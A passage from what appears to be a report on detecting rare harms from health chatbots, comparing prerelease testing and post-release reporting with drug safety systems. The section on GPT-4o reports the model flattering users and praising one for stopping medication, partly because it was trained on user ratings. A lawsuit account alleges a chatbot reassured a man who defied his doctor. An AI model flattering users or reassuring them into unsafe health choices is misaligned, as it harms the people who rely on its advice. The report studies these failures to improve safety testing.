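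Pooling trials does not solve the problem either. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 trials with 200,594 infants and found 11 cases of intussusception within 31 days among the vaccinated and nine among the unvaccinated. If all the vaccines carried RotaTeq's later estimated risk, they would have caused only one or two of those cases. Trials as large as RotaTeq's, which took four years at more than 500 sites, are also unusual. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* notes that trials of newer rotavirus vaccines have gone back to about 7,000 infants, so any risk as small as RotaTeq's has to be studied after release.

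Testing for a known rare harm should be much easier with a health assistant than with a drug, because researchers don't have to wait for the right patients to turn up. Suppose one user in 1,000 describes symptoms of a blood clot in the lung, and the assistant fails to send one in 100 of those users to hospital. It would then fail one user in 100,000, and a company would need 300,000 ordinary users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It could get the same chance by giving the assistant 300 realistic descriptions of lung clots. With 3,000 descriptions it would see about 30 failures, enough for a reasonable estimate of the rate. Graders would judge the replies themselves, so they would not have to separate the assistant's failures from the background rate of late arrivals at hospital.

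The descriptions would have to resemble what frightened people type, which means leaving out symptoms that people forget to mention. The test would also cover only the emergencies its designers thought to include. Merck knew which harm to design its trial around because RotaShield had already hurt infants, so a company testing a health assistant needs some way to learn which failures to test for.

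## Which harms were found before release and which after

A company can learn which failures to test for by studying the ones people have already found. The known harms of health assistants fall into three kinds, and each has to be searched for in a different way.

A blind spot is a common failure on a rare type of case. An assistant might mishandle severe asthma attacks most of the time, though very few of its users are having one. Testers can write such cases and try them whenever they like. A slip is a rare failure on ordinary cases, such as a dangerous answer to one in every 50,000 questions about diet. Finding slips takes a very large number of conversations. A slow harm builds up over weeks of use, for instance when a chatbot keeps agreeing with someone who is losing touch with reality. Each reply may look acceptable, so finding the harm requires following users over time.

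### Missed emergencies

The best-known blind spot emerged days after OpenAI first released ChatGPT Health. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how urgently ChatGPT Health told people to get care. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They varied each of these 60 cases in 16 ways, changing the patient's race and sex and sometimes adding an obstacle to care, such as lack of insurance, or a relative who played down the symptoms, which made 960 messages in total.

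ChatGPT Health had to answer each message with one of four letters, meaning monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians had independently decided which answers were right. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In 83 of 128 responses about problems that needed only home care, it told people to see a doctor, though it never sent them to the emergency department.

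The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) shows how uneven the failures were. It includes four textbook emergencies that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested separately.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis (acid build-up from lack of insulin) | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
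| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 52% figure therefore combines failure rates of 88% on one illness and 16% on another. Adding the textbook emergencies would lower it to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because the six illnesses were not chosen to match the ones users have. But the asthma result clearly shows a blind spot. ChatGPT Health identified that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

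A relative's reassurance also affected some answers. In borderline cases, where physicians would accept either of two levels, it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Most of the changed answers were still within the range physicians accepted.

ChatGPT Health was also unreliable at showing its crisis banner, a link to a suicide hotline that was supposed to appear when a user was at risk. One vignette described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message included only his symptoms, and in none when it also included normal blood test results. Nadkarni, the senior author, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The supplement's counts don't quite support that. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses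 when the patient had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 when the patient didn't, which is a small difference across only seven scenarios. The pattern looks closer to arbitrary than inverted, which is still a serious problem.

### The dispute over the 52% figure

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) challenge the emergency result in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They point out that all 64 responses come from four vignettes, each in 16 variants. They also object to the test's format, which made ChatGPT Health pick a letter and told it not to ask questions.

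They gave the 60 vignettes, in their basic form, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT Health was unavailable where they worked, so they did not test it. They tried four formats, and the results on the four emergency vignettes are below.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
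| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A letter only | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

In free text, the models often gave advice that depended on information they didn't have. They told the patient with possible ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, assigned letters to the free-text replies, including their own, and often scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A clinician who reviewed two of these replies considered both safe.

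The answer format does not always affect results in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma description, three of five models recommended the emergency department in at most six of 25 attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when they could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded from this experiment that natural conversation improved the results. After the larger replication showed the opposite effect, they changed the paper's title and narrowed its conclusions.

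They also disagree with Ramaswamy and colleagues about the medical urgency of the asthma case. Their clinician did not think the patient necessarily had to go to the emergency department, while Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay. The clinician was a co-author of the replication, but the three physicians who worked with Ramaswamy were also judging cases for their own study.

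The replication is a good reason to stop quoting 52% as the share of emergencies that health chatbots miss, but it doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. On the asthma vignette with test results, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 of their responses in the original format, while ChatGPT Health did so in three of 16. The six models were tested only on the basic version of the case, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

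If a phase gate required a company to keep under-triage below 25% on these vignettes, the same six models would pass in both formats that asked for a letter answer and fail in both that allowed free text. A pass mark therefore means little unless the company also fixes the format and scoring method in advance.

Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reports that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. OpenAI also said, according to Pulse, that it continuously updates the model. The objection about typical use is fair, since real users can answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect real users to get worse advice because people leave out symptoms. The continuous updates are a reason to repeat the test, which the Mount Sinai team plans to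 do.

### A possible cause, and newer models

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, think the model's main problem was too high a threshold for recommending emergency care, not a failure to recognise danger. They asked GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health in January, how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do.

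Suppose missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, and the patient has a probability p of needing emergency care. Staying at home has an expected harm of p × r, and going to hospital has an expected harm of 1 − p. The assistant should send the patient to hospital when p × r is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is greater than 1/(1 + r). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and about 9% if missing an emergency is ten times as bad.

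GPT-5-mini's probabilities separated the emergencies from the other cases well. When Yamin and colleagues told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. A blind spot can therefore be easy to fix once someone has found it. However, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than even a high threshold would predict, so the threshold is not the full explanation. Yamin and colleagues could not examine ChatGPT Health's hidden instructions or retest the January version, which is no longer available.

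They also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, without telling them how to weigh missed emergencies against wrong referrals. These models caught 94–100% of the emergencies and wrongly referred 12–28% of other patients, compared with about 10% for ChatGPT Health. The vignettes had been public for months, so some models may have seen them in training. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, which has a health assistant that competes with ChatGPT Health. Still, the results suggest that by July newer models had mostly stopped missing these emergencies.

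Researchers have found other harms. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test of 2026 models on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. OpenAI had given reporters a figure of 99% in July. If ChatGPT-5.5 missed only 1% of such cases, it would miss four or more out of 50 in only about one in 600 such tests. The cases were probably harder than OpenAI's, or the two teams defined urgent care differently. Either way, OpenAI's 99% depends heavily on the cases it chose.

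*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in psychiatric emergencies, where 23 of 415 responses (5.5%) under-triaged the patient. In those cases, the chatbots often recognized that the patient was deteriorating badly but recommended less urgent care because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent. ChatGPT Health made the same kind of mistake when it treated an asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Testers could look for this pattern in other illnesses by writing test cases for emergencies that lack the best-known warning sign.

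The chatbots stated high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they missed, so their confidence would not have warned a user. They gave 786 wrong answers across all levels of urgency, and 763 of those recommended care sooner than necessary.

### What people do with the answers

A model can give good answers without helping the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 1,300 members of the British public to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants read descriptions of medical problems as if they were the patient, then said what might be wrong and what kind of care they should seek.

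When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right level of care 56% of the time. People using the same models did so only 34% and 44% of the time, respectively, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details, and they did not always recognise the right answer when the chatbot offered it. Bean and colleagues found that conversations with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

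Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, tried to work out where accuracy was lost. It fell from 95% to 83% when patients instead of doctors wrote the question, and to 64% when the patient and chatbot had a full conversation. Another 30 points were lost between the conversation and the user's own answer. Raman and colleagues warn that this breakdown is approximate and may not apply to other products, but it suggests that a company could find about half of the problem by reading conversations and would have to find the rest by asking users what they decided.

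Testers can produce this failure at will, as they can a blind spot, but they need people as well as written cases to do so. The failure is common enough that a first cohort of a few hundred users, with a control group, would probably have revealed it. The trial shows that a company can't use a model's own test score as evidence that the public will benefit. It does not show that the chatbots made people's decisions about care worse, since the control group did no better.

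The chatbots in the trial used models from 2024, including GPT-4o, and newer ones might be better at drawing out missing details. But a more recent trial suggests that users still fail to use good advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) gave written cases to 101 American physicians, who could use GPT-5.4 for some of the cases. The physicians wrote better treatment plans with it, but they often left out its useful suggestions and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Patients probably miss good suggestions too, since doctors do.

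Google has run a larger test of the format with actual patients. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026. The trial compared two structured assistants with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. Every participant used AI, so it had the same limitation as the rofecoxib trial that had no placebo group. The patients were also about to see a clinician, which made a mistake less dangerous than it would be for someone deciding alone whether to get care.

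In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji expects models to keep improving but thinks the decisive test will be real-world triage, where clinicians still have the advantage.

### Rare dangerous answers

Good public examples of slips are harder to find. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the closest one, a poisoning. A 60-year-old man had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and ate it in place of salt for three months. He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and began hallucinating. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He spent three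 weeks in hospital.

The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not confirm what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide and said that the context mattered. It did not give a specific health warning or ask, as a doctor presumably would, why they wanted to know.

This failure is a slip when counted against all diet questions, which are common and rarely get answers that lead to poisoning. But it may have been common for that one question, since the doctors got a similar answer when they tried a similar question. That would make it a blind spot that nobody had thought to test. A slip can become a blind spot once someone identifies the situation that causes it, and testers can then check every new model for it. Similarly, researchers designed the RotaTeq trial to check for the bowel obstructions seen with RotaShield.

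Testers who don't yet know what harm to look for can only review a large number of replies. If one reply in 50,000 to ordinary diet questions were dangerous, they would need to review 150,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the rule of three. At ten minutes per reply, this would take one clinician more than 12 years of full-time work, and the clinician would also have to recognise the dangerous reply.

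Some failures on ordinary questions are common enough for a much smaller review to find. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, describes a study of four leading chatbots in which some answers advised giving infants water, which can be dangerous for young babies, and others left out emergency precautions about miscarriage. Parents ask questions like these every day, so a small supervised cohort might well have included them.

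Wu and colleagues argue that expert review of a sample of answers cannot systematically detect the rare, severe failures that matter most. Their benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. Physicians created 1,000 variants of these cases by changing details that should not affect the recommendations. All the models did worse on the variants. A company could look for slips the same way, by rewording each ordinary question hundreds of times and checking for answers that change when they shouldn't.

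Depending on the model, AI systems gave advice that could have caused severe harm if a doctor had followed it in 2.9–24.6% of the NOHARM cases. The cases were complicated enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so these rates don't apply to the average question from the public. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Omissions are particularly hard for users to report because a reply can look complete to someone who doesn't know what is missing.

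### Harm that builds up over weeks

The test of ChatGPT Health's triage, the replication of that test and the psychiatric study each used single messages, so they could not detect harms that develop slowly. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Ordinary prerelease tests missed a risk in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The BBC reported that one user said ChatGPT had praised them for stopping their medication.

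In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had scored well on its standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test had liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the training that had kept flattery under control.

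The flattery was common enough for a small cohort to notice, but its harm builds up slowly, as a person who hears every day that a bad idea is brilliant becomes more committed to it. OpenAI had staged testing and an early warning, but no criterion for stopping the release in response. It has since said that it will block a release over problems like this even when it can't measure them precisely. The quick withdrawal supports the argument that software is easy to reverse, but it depended on the change being so obvious that users complained within days. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use for months.

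In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of serious mental health problems among its users. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users then, so these percentages amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure.

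The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems, which also occur in people who don't use it. If ChatGPT does make some users worse, it does so slowly.

A cohort of 3,000 would include about two people a week with signs of psychosis or mania, too few to compare two versions of a chatbot. Detecting that a new version had doubled the weekly rate from 0.07% to 0.14% would take about 34,000 users in each group, by the formula for comparing two groups. That would be huge for a drug trial, but it is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, so OpenAI could run the comparison as an A/B test. It would have to keep people on the same version for long enough and measure their condition as well as whether they liked the replies.

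Two lawsuits filed in 2026 describe harms that may also have developed over many conversations. The Florida man who says ChatGPT delayed treatment for his pulmonary embolism, a pastor, claims that it often wrapped dangerous medical advice in spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. His suit also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

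The other plaintiff, David Rosenthal, 39, from Washington, says ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he went against his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT.

These are allegations, and a court would have to decide whether ChatGPT's advice caused either man's illness. The pastor's suit concerns an earlier version of ChatGPT (eWeek, *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS*, 2026), and Rosenthal went into hospital before ChatGPT Health existed, so both suits are weak evidence about the product OpenAI now offers. If the allegations are true, a tester could have found some of the problems before release by typing in the symptoms of a lung clot,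 but would probably not have reproduced a long exchange with a chatbot that had come to sound like a spiritual adviser.

### What a phased release would have caught

The table gives the earliest stage at which a careful company would have had a good chance of finding each harm.

| Harm | Kind | How it came to light | Earliest good chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed asthma emergencies and unreliable crisis banners | Blind spot | Researchers tested written cases just after the first release | Written cases, before anyone used the product |
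| Users not benefiting from accurate models | Like a blind spot, but needs users | Randomised trial | First supervised cohort, with a control group |
| Bromide poisoning | Slip, or an untested blind spot | Doctors treated the patient | Probably only after wide release |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Slow harm | Users complained | Expert testing, which did raise doubts |
| Psychosis or suicidal planning, if ChatGPT worsens it | Slow harm | OpenAI analysed conversations | Large controlled cohort, followed for months |
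| Injuries alleged in the two lawsuits | Unclear, possibly slow harm | The users sued | Long test conversations, or follow-up of a large cohort |

The public record makes prerelease testing look less useful than it is, because companies rarely publish details of the dangerous answers they find and fix before release, while poisonings and lawsuits get attention. Duke's reports of Scout's dose errors are an exception.

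The missed emergencies would have been the easiest harm to find before release. Five people ran the Mount Sinai tests in three days, though writing the cases and checking them against medical guidelines took more work. OpenAI had far more physicians available and could have done something similar before giving anyone access. The results came out five months before the wide release, so OpenAI also had time to respond. It later reported much better triage figures, but no rule required it to show outsiders that it had fixed the problem before giving more people access.

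The bromide poisoning is the hardest to fit into a phased programme, because any reasonable list of test questions would probably have left it out. Doctors could connect it to an unusual cause because bromide poisoning is now very rare and a blood test can confirm it. If the same bad advice had led to a heart attack, they might never have asked whether the patient had used a chatbot.

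## Whether reporting after release would catch rare harms

A single doctor rarely sees enough cases of a common illness to suspect that a product is causing some of them. Drug regulators therefore pool reports from many doctors and patients and look for a safety signal, which is a pattern that suggests a new harm and calls for investigation. This works only if someone suspects the product and has somewhere to send a report. A person harmed by a health assistant's advice may never suspect the advice, and has no obvious place to report the harm.

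### From reports to signals

In March 2026 FDA began replacing FAERS, its database of drug reports, with a new system, AEMS. FDA planned to move the device reports in MAUDE to AEMS in May. AEMS opened with 32.8 million drug reports, 48% of them from patients and others who weren't health professionals, according to Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*.

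A raw count of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a drug is. The arthritis drug Humira has more than 660,000 reports, the most of any product, but drugs get more reports when more people take them and when they have been on sale longer. Analysts therefore use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of problems in one drug's reports with the mix in reports on all other drugs. Suppose a database contains these reports (the numbers are invented).

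| | Liver failure | Other adverse events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Liver failure makes up 1.2% of the new drug's reports and 0.2% of the reports for other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 6. At the other drugs' share, the new drug would have had two reports of liver failure, but it had 12.

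Analysts also calculate the reporting odds ratio, which is (12 ÷ 988) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 998,000), or about 6.1. To see whether chance could explain it, they work out a standard error on the logarithmic scale. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, uses the standard formula:

√(1/12 + 1/988 + 1/2,000 + 1/998,000) ≈ 0.29

The 95% confidence interval is exp(ln 6.1 ± 1.96 × 0.29), or about 3.4 to 10.7. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 12 reports of liver failure, because the other three counts are much larger.

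A common rule is to look further if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. The new drug easily meets both conditions. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) calls this only a "signal of disproportionate reporting". Someone still has to check whether the drug's label already mentions liver failure, then read the reports to see whether the liver failed after the patient started the drug and whether the patient was taking something else that damages the liver. Many of these signals are false alarms.

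The ratio also doesn't measure risk, because the table doesn't include the number of people who took the drug. The 12 cases could have come from 5,000 patients or five million. If a news story prompted doctors to report 12 more cases that they would otherwise have left unreported, the odds ratio would double to 12 even though the drug hadn't changed. If they sent in 1,000 extra reports of rashes instead, the ratio would fall to 3.

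Cutroneo and colleagues think the method works best for rare, serious events that, when they do occur, are often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. A cluster of bromide poisonings among chatbot users would stand out in the same way, but people who reached hospital late because of a chatbot would be hard to spot among the many who arrive late anyway.

### How much goes unreported

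*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the drug reactions found through an intensive search, such as close patient monitoring, with those reported to the official system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Even for particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

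Later work still relies on that review, and more recent figures vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off. The national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases. Staff at one Australian hospital had reported 72% of severe skin reactions, so low reporting isn't inevitable. Hospitals' internal incident reporting has a similar problem. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 95% of the safety events documented in medical records never reach official incident reports.

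Under-reporting doesn't change the ratio calculated from the two-by-two table if doctors leave out the same proportion of every kind of event, because all four numbers shrink by the same proportion. But a rare harm may never reach three reports. When 6% of cases lead to a report, a harm has to happen about 105 times for a 95% chance of at least three reports. If the harm affects one user in 100,000, that takes about 10.5 million users.

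A harm that affected one user in 100,000 would injure 3,000 of ChatGPT's 300 million health users. If 6% of those injuries led to reports, as with drugs, there would be 180 reports, which could be enough to reveal the harm if the illness was unusual enough to stand out. If only one injury in 1,000 led to a report, there would be three. The true reporting rate for chatbots is probably closer to one in 1,000, because doctors routinely ask patients which drugs they take but don't routinely ask what a chatbot told them.

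### Searching records instead of waiting for reports

FDA also uses a system called Sentinel to look for harm in existing records. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (2026), the agency sends the same query to organisations that hold insurance claims or medical records, and each one runs it on its own data and returns only totals. Unlike spontaneous reports, Sentinel therefore provides a denominator, the number of people among whom the harms are counted.

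*Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* (2026) is a typical study. It used claims from four national insurers and one state's Medicaid programme to examine strokes and bleeding in people taking blood thinners for an irregular heartbeat. Pharmacy claims show who filled a prescription and when, and hospital claims show who later had a stroke, so a case can be counted even if nobody suspected the drug. Europe has a newer network for such studies, DARWIN EU, which *Navigating Non-interventional Post-authorization Studies in East Asia* describes alongside Sentinel.

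A harm that nobody has thought of is harder to find in records. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (2025) warns that methods that are good at detecting known drug reactions may be worse at detecting new ones, because doctors record known and new reactions differently.

Sentinel could not currently study a health assistant. It relies on insurance claims, which show who had a stroke but not who had asked a chatbot about a numb arm the day before, because nobody bills an insurer for a conversation with ChatGPT.

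### What MAUDE shows about AI devices

Makers of AI medical devices have to report serious problems, and their discouraging record gives some idea of what a reporting duty for health assistants would achieve.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 MAUDE reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may have been more conscientious about reporting, so the high count doesn't show that these products were the most dangerous.

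None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. These gaps matter more for AI than for most devices, because software that works well in one hospital can fail in another with different patients.

Some of the categories were also wrong. Two reports were filed as deaths, but one death was unrelated to the device, according to the report's text, and nothing in the other report indicated that the device was involved. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a problem and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The maker reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

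In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) checked the coding of 1,841 reports by having GPT-4.1 code each one independently. Its codes differed from the manufacturer's on whether the event was a death, an injury or a malfunction in only 119 cases (6%), but differed far more often on what had gone wrong with the device. Four people reviewed a sample of the disagreements, and when they preferred one code for the cause, they chose the model's 74% of the time. Many reports coded as poor image quality were about broken ultrasound probes, so a count of problems with "AI devices" can include many hardware faults.

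In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with recalled devices and looked for matching safety reports. Of 903 AI devices, 43 had been recalled. For 22 of them, the team found no report in MAUDE and no safety notice from regulators in 18 European countries, so anyone relying on those databases would have had no warning of about half the recalls. The team matched records by the names of devices and makers, so they may have missed some.

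The hardest problem is that some failures don't fit any category. Babic and colleagues give the example of software that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 have it. No single patient's result proves the software wrong, because an 80% chance leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. MAUDE has no category for this, or for software that slowly gets worse as its patients change or makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than another. A health assistant that began missing 2% of emergencies instead of 1% would be a failure of the same kind, because no single user or doctor could notice the change.

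Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should report to the FDA every three months on the device's performance and on changes to its training data and how people use it. These updates would suit a health assistant better than individual reports, because its maker, unlike its users, can calculate rates.

### Who has to report a chatbot's mistakes

FDA requires reports about a health assistant only if it regulates the product as a medical device, and other laws add fewer reporting requirements than their names suggest.

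Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines serious incidents to include a death or serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. This would cover a user who dies after a chatbot tells them to stay at home, but the company can report the death only if it finds out about it. For AI products that count as medical devices, Europe plans to collect manufacturers' reports in a shared database, EUDAMED. The part for safety reports was not yet running when *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* came out in February 2026.

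California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. Such incidents include stolen models, loss of control over a model, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A missed blood clot doesn't qualify, even if the same mistake happens in 1,000 separate conversations. Starting in July 2027, another California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but those reports won't count injuries.

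The information needed to detect harm is also more scattered than it is for a drug.

| | Prescription drug | AI device in a hospital | Health assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report harm to FDA | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, importer and hospital | Nobody, unless it is regulated as a device |
| Who knows that a person used it | Pharmacy and insurer | Hospital | The company |
| Who has the denominator | Insurers, for their members | Hospital, for its patients | The company |
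| Who knows what happened to the person | Insurer and hospital | Hospital | Insurer and hospital, if the person sought care |

An insurer can connect a drug to a stroke because it pays for both the prescription and the stroke treatment. With a health assistant, the company has the record of the conversation and the hospital has the record of the injury, and neither has a duty to link them. The public has learned of possible injuries mainly from a journal article and lawsuits.

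### Why outsiders can't easily check

Independent researchers could make up for some of this by testing the products themselves. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt, which ran into five problems. The researchers wanted to know whether chatbots give different people different health advice, and whether they give in to users who push back. They invented users who differed in location, browsing history, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about topics such as vaccination into long conversations.

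Plain factual questions got stable answers, so they didn't reveal the flattery that appeared later in a conversation. A useful test might have a patient play down chest pain several times to see whether the chatbot eventually agrees.

Nobody outside the company that runs a chatbot knows which facts about a user affect its answers. These could include the user's location, past conversations, subscription or device. Researchers also can't always reset a chatbot to a clean state, so when two invented users get different answers, the difference could be due to their profiles, chance or something else.

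The third was access. Terms of service, message limits and bot-blocking software prevent large-scale testing in a browser, and researchers who persist risk losing their accounts or being sued. They can send questions through the interface companies provide for programmers, but that version may lack the memory and safety filters ordinary users get.

The fourth was how to judge the answers. A reply can be accurate and still reassure someone too much. Human reviewers apply different standards, and an AI reviewer may be biased toward agreeable answers in the same way as the tested model.

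The fifth was that the product kept changing without a version number, so nobody repeating a test could know whether they were testing the same product. Yamin's team had run into the same problem with ChatGPT Health.

Gorijavolu and colleagues conclude that no reliable framework exists for independently evaluating how these chatbots behave in ordinary use. That is fair for long, personalised conversations, but the Mount Sinai tests show that outsiders can already learn useful things by testing chatbots with single questions. Outsiders can't look for harms that build up slowly, or for very rare mistakes.

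Some of the remedies Gorijavolu and colleagues ask for would be easy to adopt. A company could show a version number next to each answer, publish a log of changes that affect health advice, and disclose which kinds of personal information influence its answers without revealing how. It could also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow agreed rules, with little downside except embarrassment. Gorijavolu and colleagues also want health chatbots to have ongoing monitoring and regular safety reports, modelled on the FDA's power to order surveillance of certain devices after they go on sale.

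### What a company can find in its own conversations

Unlike any drug maker, a chatbot company has a record of every use of its product. If a journal reported a second bromide poisoning, the company could search for every conversation that mentions sodium bromide, read the replies, block the advice that day, and message the people who had received it. A drug company would have to write to doctors and hope they passed on the warning, because it doesn't know who is taking its pills.

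A company's search of its chat logs doesn't depend on anyone sending in a report, so under-reporting doesn't matter for mistakes that show up in the text. The company can also count exactly how many people asked about low-salt diets and how many of them got bad advice, and it can identify which version of the model gave it.

Some companies already work this way. OpenAI has its automated monitors, and Hippocratic AI, which sells voice agents that phone patients, draws on more than 115 million patient interactions. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used signs of trouble in those calls, such as patients hesitating or asking for clarification, to find faults that tidy test data had missed. It reports a clinical safety score of 99.9% across more than 10 million calls. If that means one call in 1,000 had a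 safety error, the company was in a position to find and study about 10,000 such calls, which is data a drug maker would value highly.

Searching for an unknown mistake is much harder than searching for bromide. Suppose one reply in 50,000 is dangerous, and a monitoring program catches 90% of the dangerous replies and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. In a billion replies, it would flag 18,000 dangerous ones and about ten million safe ones, so only about one flagged reply in 560 would be dangerous. A second, stricter program could shorten the list, but it would also discard some of the dangerous replies.

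### What the conversation leaves out

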